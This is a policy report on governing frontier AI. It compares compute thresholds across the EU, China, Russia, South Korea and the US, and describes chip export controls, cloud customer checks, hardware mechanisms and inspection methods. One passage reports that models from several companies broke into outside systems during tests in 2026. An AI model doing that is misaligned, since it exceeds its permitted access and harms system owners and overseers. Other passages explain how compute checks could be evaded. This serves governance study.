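Later summits moved away from control. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. In New Delhi a year later, developers made voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The G7 group of rich democracies did much the same in June 2026. France invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with the leaders in Évian, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for voluntary company reports on risk, in their texts.

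### China's new organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam had joined them by the end of the month, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

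The standing committee of China's parliament approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He also spoke of the need to get the organisation running, so WAICO is still more of a legal commitment than a working institution.

The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body that includes several WAICO members, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Guo stressed practical cooperation and help for developing countries. None of these accounts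 mentions inspections, licences or a way to stop a model.

WAICO could still have some influence over the conditions that models must meet through its work on standards. If its members adopted Chinese testing standards, developers would have to meet those standards to sell in dozens of countries. That would help Chinese companies, which already test their models to them. China would also gain influence over other countries' rules without letting anyone examine its own laboratories.

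UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Yet inspections would matter most in those few countries or companies. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent.

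### Why governments grant so little

The American government objects in principle to international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The United States had let Resolution 79/325 pass by consensus a month earlier, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members. The Associated Press reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay the only other country opposed. An American diplomat said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The United States then sent a White House adviser rather than a minister to speak in Geneva.

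The United States cooperates with other countries on AI supply and adoption. Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Neither document gives foreigners the right to inspect American models.

China takes almost the opposite position on the UN, with a similar result. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI, but also called for respect for national sovereignty. Xinhua reported that when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, named sovereignty, fairness and transparency as the principles to follow. This position would give every government a say in international rules while leaving each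 in control of AI within its own borders.

Russia shares this view. In July 2025, Russia, China and the other members of the BRICS group of emerging economies declared in Rio de Janeiro that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and that cooperation should respect each country's own laws. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes both countries, invoke equality and consultation in a declaration reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The declaration lists nine countries but not India, which also belongs to the bloc. Russia also has its own reason to resist an international body that could stop a Russian model, because such a body would be the kind of external "off switch" that Putin wants to avoid.

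Most governments without a frontier developer have priorities other than creating an inspectorate, even though they would have little to lose from inspections because inspectors would rarely visit them. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, whereas most other groups put safety first. Countries with few data centres will understandably ask for computing power before they ask for the right to inspect it elsewhere.

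### For and against an inspectorate

Some of the best-known support for international AI inspectors came from OpenAI, a company they would inspect. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The authority they proposed could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how companies release models. Altman repeated the IAEA comparison at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

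Competition between countries is the best argument for international inspections. A government that slows its own developers takes a risk if it cannot tell whether a rival has done the same, and it has little reason to believe the rival's inspectors. Neutral inspectors could give both sides evidence that they would not accept from each other. Because computing power is concentrated, inspectors could start with a limited number of very large sites. National regulators can't inspect a foreign company's models themselves if its home government blocks the export of the weights.

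Nuclear experts are among those who doubt that the IAEA's model would work for AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House argued that the IAEA's work depends on materials that inspectors can define, measure and trace. Uranium has a physical source and can't be duplicated, whereas a company can copy a model's weights in minutes. The same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, and inspectors would have to keep revising any list of sites worth inspecting as algorithms improve.

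Solving the technical problems would not answer Kratsios's objection. He argues that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from benefiting from AI. An inspectorate would also collect the most valuable secrets of competing companies and countries in one place, where thieves or member governments might try to get them. A body powerful enough to stop any model could misuse that power, and voters could not remove its leaders.

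A UN advisory body considered an international AI agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend one at that stage. It proposed the panel and the dialogue instead, but said that governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The case for reconsidering an agency is stronger now because, in the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests, and the UN's panel could offer no assurance that more capable models would be safe.

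Even so, inspectors could do little alone about a violation they found. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, could each veto any punishment against themselves. An AI inspectorate could still tell other governments that a country had broken an agreement, and they could respond with their own sanctions or export controls.

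## One model under each set of rules

Before governments could let an international body limit AI models, they would have to agree on which models to limit, but their own rules cover very different ones. To compare these rules, suppose a large company trains a language model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word). The company first uses the model internally, then sells access through an API, and some months later publishes the weights.

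### How much computation the model needs

Several of the rules depend on training compute. A common approximation needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. Passing a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For the example model:

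6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would need almost six months to train the model.

The calculation is for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation. A model with 2 trillion parameters, four times as many as the example model, that used 50 billion per token would need 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the same 20 trillion tokens, a tenth of the example model's compute.

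### Which rules cover the model

| Rule | Test | Does it cover the example model? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's law on large foundation models | At least 1 billion parameters, plus five other criteria | Yes, if it meets the other criteria |
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and able to generate text, images or video | Yes, 600 times over |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Yes, 6 times over |
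| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | No, it reaches 60 percent |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, plus risk criteria | No, it reaches 60 percent |
| China's filing system | Can influence or mobilise the public | Yes, if offered to the mainland public |
| China's draft export list | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten | Only if it ranks in the top ten |
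| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | The company cannot tell without asking |

The two EU figures have different legal force, because the lower one comes from non-binding guidelines. In exceptional cases, a model above it may not count as general-purpose, or a model below it may. The Commission's draft had set this figure lower still, at 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Even under the final figure, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the threshold by July 2025, and another 126 that might qualify, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

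The AI Act itself sets the higher figure, but reaching it only creates a presumption. The company can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the company is told that the Commission agrees, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties have applied since the model reached the threshold. A company that waits for an answer before doing any safety work therefore takes a risk.

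The example model falls below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California and South Korea, but training it on 34 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would take it past that figure. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and South Korea counts cumulative compute, so a company could exceed the threshold well after the main training run. Exceeding it may not be enough in South Korea, because ZwillGen describes the category as systems that exceed the threshold *and* whose operation may pose systemic risk. No model met the South Korean threshold when the government proposed it in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily.

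China's filing test does not depend on a model's size. The example model is below the draft export list's limits for compute and parameters, so whether the list covers it would depend on whether it ranks in the "top ten." Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, reports that this phrase refers to mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model that nobody outside the company has tested has no such rank, so the ranking test is hard to apply before release.

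The content of the 20 trillion tokens could also matter more than their number. The draft would restrict exports of models of any size if they were trained on what China classes as "important data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

In the United States, the company could not tell from its own records whether its model meets the executive order's threshold, because the threshold is secret. Two models trained with the same compute could be treated differently if one were much better at breaking into computers.

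### One billion parameters in Russia and the EU

How closely Russia's threshold matches the EU's lower one depends heavily on the amount of training data. The Russian law starts at 1 billion parameters, and the EU threshold is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which the Commission says is typical for training a model of that size on a large dataset.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | Training compute | Compared with the EU's 10<sup>23</sup> | Compared with the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> |
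|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 800 times below | About 80,000 times below |
| Trained on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Slightly above | About 80 times below |

Both models meet Russia's size test. A billion-parameter model reaches the EU's lower threshold only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the example model uses.

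In practice, Russia's other criteria should exclude many small models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko note that a model must meet all six criteria at once, including performance at or above human level.

China and the EU would each treat the 2-trillion-parameter model described earlier in the opposite way from the example model. China's draft would restrict its export because of its size, while the EU would not presume systemic risk, because its compute is below 10<sup>25</sup>. Neither result is strong evidence of which model is more dangerous.

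### Who can act at each stage

The next table follows the example model from training to open release and assumes the company plans to sell in the EU. The American and Chinese entries each apply to a company based in that country or, for China's filing system, to one that serves the mainland public.

| Stage | Who must be told | Who can permit it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | European Commission | In China, an ethics committee, often the company's own | No state body under a published AI rule |
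| Internal use | European Commission, if the AI Act applies | Nobody outside the company | European Commission, if the AI Act applies |
| API launch | European Commission; China's internet regulator (CAC); US agencies if the company volunteers | CAC; Russia's government for reserved uses, from March 2027 | European Commission, CAC, and South Korean and Indian authorities, each in its own market; US Commerce Department, on disputed grounds |
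| Weight release | European Commission; China's commerce ministry, if the draft list covers the model | China's commerce ministry, by automatic licence under the draft | Before publication, the European Commission for the EU market or the US Commerce Department on disputed grounds; afterwards, nobody can recall the copies |

During the six months of training, the company has to notify only the Commission about the model. The run would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about a month, but the company must give notice within two weeks of knowing that it will. The notice gives the Commission time to prepare questions but no right to halt the run.

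Internal use is the least regulated stage. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to it, China's filing rules do not cover it, and South Korea excludes internal use for experiments and testing, according to ZwillGen.

A larger model would bring more duties, but the company would still not need a state permit to start training it. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cross every compute threshold in the comparison. California would require a large developer to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. South Korea's safety duties could apply once the company offered the model there, and exporting the model's core technology from China would need a licence under the draft.

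Regulators gain much stronger authority at the API launch, because the CAC and the Commission can each keep the model off their own market and the company can still switch it off.

Releasing the weights removes that option. If a Chinese company's model was on the draft list, the commerce ministry would have a record of the release. The registration rule also covers exports that were already under way when Announcement 48 appeared.

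In the EU, responsibility for an altered copy depends on how much compute the modification uses. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only after using more than a third of the original training compute, which is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the example model. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The limit for the example model is therefore about one-sixth as high if the original company kept its token count secret.

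Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than either limit, so a person who did this and put the modified model online would normally not become a provider under the guidelines.

### Why compute is a weakening measure

Compute became a popular threshold because a company knows how much it will use before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A government that wants any say over training therefore has few alternatives, even if compute predicts ability only roughly.

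*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on performance. This criticism has become stronger as developers have found ways to improve models besides increasing training compute. They can let a finished model spend longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute, or train a small model on a large one's answers. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of such answers would need 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the example model's total, and could gain much of the larger model's ability.

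Better algorithms have a similar effect. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, which cuts the compute needed to a third each year, a company could match the example model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after one year and about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two, below the EU's presumption threshold. At the fastest rate, which cuts it to a sixtieth, the company would need only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after one year.

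Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on what it is for, so a single number cannot serve every purpose for long. The EU's category covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which gives the Commission a reason to raise the threshold as those models grow. If it rose tenfold, the presumption would no longer cover the example model. But if the aim is to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because such a model becomes cheaper to train each year.

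Regulators can compensate by combining compute with judgement. The Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> if its capabilities or impact warrant it. The threshold seems more useful for deciding early which training runs to ask about than for measuring danger. Officials can later correct the selection with tests, but only if somebody has a reason to test models below the threshold.

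### Agreeing on what to limit

Suppose the EU, Russia, South Korea, China and the United States promised to tell one another before anyone trained a new frontier model, and each used its own definition of the term. The EU would report the example model, but South Korea would not. Russian officials would have to predict whether it would perform at human level, and Chinese officials whether it would reach the top ten. The United States would have to predict its result on a cyber benchmark that it might refuse to show the others. All five could keep the promise and still disagree about whether the model should have been reported.

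The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes closest to a common standard, since it appears in California's law, South Korea's rules and China's draft. But South Korea took the figure from a US national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily, so the agreement is weaker evidence that 10<sup>26</sup> marks a dangerous level of ability than three independent choices would be. Crossing it triggers safety duties in California and South Korea, and would require an export licence under China's draft. None of the three caps training at that figure, whereas some draft treaties would use a compute limit as a cap.

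Governments that agreed on a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still need to agree on how to count training compute. The example model is at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when its main training run ends. If the company then added 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning, a cumulative count would reach 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above the ceiling. If counting stopped at the end of the main run, the model would stay under the ceiling however much reinforcement learning the company added.

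## Who controls chips and data centres

Any limit on training compute would have to be enforced through chips, which officials can count more easily than they can measure a model. But the governments with power over chips are often not the ones that regulate models. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while the Dutch government decides where ASML may sell the machines that print the most advanced chips. The US government's legal authority to stop a model is disputed, but it has required licences for AI chip exports since 2022. The Chinese government can keep any chatbot off its own market, but Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best chips for training.

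### From lithography machines to cloud services

| Step | Main companies | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | Tokyo Electron; Applied Materials | Japan; United States |
| Fabrication and advanced packaging | TSMC; Samsung; Intel | Taiwan; South Korea; United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
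| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba | United States; China |

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. A government that controls either can delay production.

Several of these governments restrict sales to China under their own laws. The Netherlands has not let ASML sell its most advanced machines there, and since 2023 has also required licences for some older ones. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls the same year. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, on a list of buyers that companies need a licence to supply. South Korea can require approval before companies export memory technology that it classes as a "national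 core technology". EU law sets common rules for such exports, but national authorities decide on licences, so the Commission, which can fine OpenAI, cannot block a shipment from ASML.

American law applies at almost every step, because the "foreign direct product rule" covers chips made abroad with certain American technology or tools, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. Even South Korean companies need American permission to equip their factories in China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that Samsung and SK hynix now get it through annual licences, which replaced a standing authorisation.

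The country where a data centre stands adds a third layer of authority, because it controls the land, electricity and building permits. Malaysian officials could enter a data centre in Johor, for example, while American officials would need an invitation. The American government can still stop that data centre from getting new chips.

### Chip exports to China

US export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them began in October 2022. A 2023 rule extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo and refined limits on American companies' support for advanced Chinese chipmaking, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

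In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened its licensing policy for advanced AI chips. Officials had normally refused licences, but they now judge applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports on documents showing that the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

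Chinese companies could also try to get chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing. Quartz (2026) reported that this raised the question of whether Chinese companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had since bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, stated in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that a licence requirement older than the Diffusion Rule still applied to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located.

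That still left renting. A Chinese developer could pay a foreign company for time on chips it never owned.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

The bureau closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter or transferor knows that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Officials will decide applications case by case.

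The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A data centre can therefore offer these customers about 760 H100s without a licence. At the useful speed assumed for the 500-billion-parameter example model, these chips would take just over six years to train that model and about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is enough for ordinary business use and small models, but not for frontier training at one site.

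A company might instead rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share resources and work as a whole. It is less clear whether ten unrelated providers would count as linked because one customer ran a single training job across them. The providers might not know about one another, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge. Splitting a run this way is difficult but becoming more practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 survey of hardware controls, cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

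The rule also applies after a sale. If a data centre in Thailand begins serving a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips, it needs a licence then. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt. A data centre relying on that exemption would have to make sure its customer did not also use the chips to train a language model.

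Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January, so the threshold could still change. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including that rule's separate export category for model weights.

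The United States has no comparable domestic limit. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required reports on domestic clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An American company can now use that many chips without telling any federal regulator what it is training.

### Three bills in the defence package

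Congress may soon write stricter controls into the annual defence act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills, none of them yet law:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
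- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

The first bill would move part of the decision from the president to Congress, which matters because this administration has both loosened and tightened the controls within a year. The MATCH Act would put more pressure on the Netherlands and Japan. Under the act, ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, would need American permission to service restricted machines there. Negotiators had already softened this provision from an outright ban.

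China's embassy in Washington objected in July that the bills would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Powers in China, Russia and Europe

China's draft export list includes technology for computing clusters, which make thousands of chips work as one machine. Chinese companies have a particular reason to be good at this, since they can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, for example, joins 384 of its own Ascend chips. The proposed controls would keep some of that know-how in China. But foreign developers who can buy Nvidia's chips and networking equipment need it less than the world needs ASML's machines.

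China gets stronger leverage from materials. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts, but in November it suspended them for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. China also agreed to general licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. Each side can therefore hurt the other's industry, but China's materials controls don't show it what anyone is training.

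Registers of data centres could provide some of that information. Russia amended its communications law in 2025 to define data centres and create a state register of them. The register could help officials confirm who owns the data centre behind a sovereign or national model, but not which chips are inside or what they run. The EU also has a database, because its energy-efficiency rules require most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity to report their energy use. A cluster big enough for frontier training would be far above that size. But the reports are meant to save energy, and the AI Office would need other powers to ask about a training run.

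South Korea's influence over hardware comes from memory chips. Its government could slow AI companies worldwide by withholding exports of these chips, but that would damage two of the country's largest companies.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A cloud company already knows much of what a regulator would want to know, including how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. It can also cut off access within minutes. Under the usual proposal, the provider would confirm who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the computing for, in a version of the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out.

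The January rule on chips for China includes such checks. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give the bureau a list of any intended remote users who are based, or have a parent company, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. They must also verify the buyer's customer checks and its limits on remote access and on transferring model weights. The November rule requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership themselves. A company in Kuala Lumpur therefore enforces American policy on its own customers without Malaysia's government having any part in the decision.

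*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. That figure comes from customers who were not trying to hide their training. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when customers disguise it.

Developers could also avoid the checks by splitting a training job among several providers. The survey cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, could have been divided into 58 pieces of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If each piece went to a different provider and only jobs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP were reportable, no provider would have to report anything. Money launderers split transactions in the same way, and banks share information to catch them. Cloud companies would need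 to share information too, but their checks would still not cover developers that own their data centres.

### Checking where a chip is

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates each chip's location using server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

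The delay method relies on the maximum speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and gets the answer two milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer in less than about 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless a device near the server can answer as if it were the chip.

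Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown's CSET that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, but easily good enough to show that a chip is not in Shenzhen. Nvidia has not given a start date. A location check can't identify who is using the chip, so it helps against smuggling but does little to enforce the new rule on renting.

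### Mechanisms that need new chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and by how well they suit domestic rules, a deal between two countries, a treaty with many members, or voluntary measures by companies. These are some of the most important:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
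| Cloud companies' usage records | Usable now | Domestic rules |
| Customer checks | Near-term | Domestic rules |
| Chip export controls | In use | Deal between two countries |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Deal between two countries |
| Inspection of data centres | Usable now | Treaty |
| Counter on the chip that records computation | Needs research | Treaty |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | Treaty |
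| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research | Treaty |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve | Speculative | Treaty |

Usage records suit a domestic regulator because it can punish a provider that falsifies them. A foreign government has no such power and would have to trust both the provider and the provider's government. Treaty proposals therefore rely on chips that could produce evidence by themselves.

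Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers added the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's low-level software can access them. A counter suitable for a treaty would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip each permit a set amount of computation and then stop working until they receive a new signed licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attacks. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but could slow the chip because all its data would pass through the guard.

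No protection would stop a determined government from opening a few chips in a laboratory. But altering thousands one by one would be impractical, and Ansari argues that protections need only ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find later. A worse danger is that a government could plant a weakness at the factory, which would affect every chip in the batch.

The survey cites estimates that these designs would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips have the new parts. Counting from early 2026, that means sometime between late 2031 and 2034. A few governments could insist on such parts while chipmaking is as concentrated as it is now, which Ansari expects to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036. That leaves almost no time to spare, though the ratings and dates rest on one author's reading of published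 work, and chip companies may be further along than they have disclosed.

### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that American export controls have an effect comes from Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. By the UN panel's figures, China's share of the world's largest AI supercomputers is also a fifth of the American share, although many things besides export controls explain that.

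Smuggling weakens export controls. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people smuggle computers with its chips into China. Federal investigators are looking into rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies, according to Nash. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough for 14 clusters of 10,000 chips. Such a wide range is a reason to track chips, because officials can hardly tell whether their policy is working without a better estimate of how many are smuggled.

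China's own chip production is growing from a low level. Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Huawei may not meet that target, and each of its chips was less powerful than Nvidia's best. But Chinese factories have a guaranteed market as long as their customers cannot count on foreign supply. A game-theoretic study that Ansari cites finds that controls can speed up the target's own innovation if they are too strict and invite evasion if they are too lax.

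The risk of monitoring from abroad is a second reason to buy Chinese chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. It has since adopted tracking software for some foreign customers, which Faisal notes can support US government audits. Beijing could see this as confirming its suspicions, even though the software is meant to catch smugglers. On 17 November China's commerce ministry also warned of countermeasures against the new data-centre controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

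The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, and the United States could offer to relax them in a negotiation, but they also seem to make later cooperation harder. A chip that reports its position to an American company is a poor starting point for a treaty with China, which would want to know who receives the data and who could switch the chip off. As Huawei's share of the Chinese market grows, American law will also apply to fewer of the chips used there. Beijing would have to order Huawei to build a counter or an off-switch into its chips.

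## How compliance could be verified, and whose consent it needs

Inspectors could check compliance without waiting for new chips, by counting the chips in a data centre, reading its electricity meters, repeating part of a training run or questioning the staff. But they would need permission to enter, and as of December 2026 no AI law or treaty obliges a country to admit foreign inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that governments' ability to reach an agreement may depend on being able to tell whether the others are keeping it.

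### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) start from the principle that any collection of chips big enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Inspectors then have three tasks.

| Task | Main methods |
|---|---|
| Keep monitored sites within the rules | Resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeating declared work |
| Keep new chips from leaving the system | Tracking each chip from factory to data centre, inspecting factories, blocking transfers |
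| Find undeclared capacity | Satellites, electricity and sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers |

At a monitored site, the owner declares what the chips are doing and inspectors check the declaration, for example by repeating some of the work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, so inspectors can pick two consecutive copies, rerun the training from the first and see whether they get nearly the same weights as the second.

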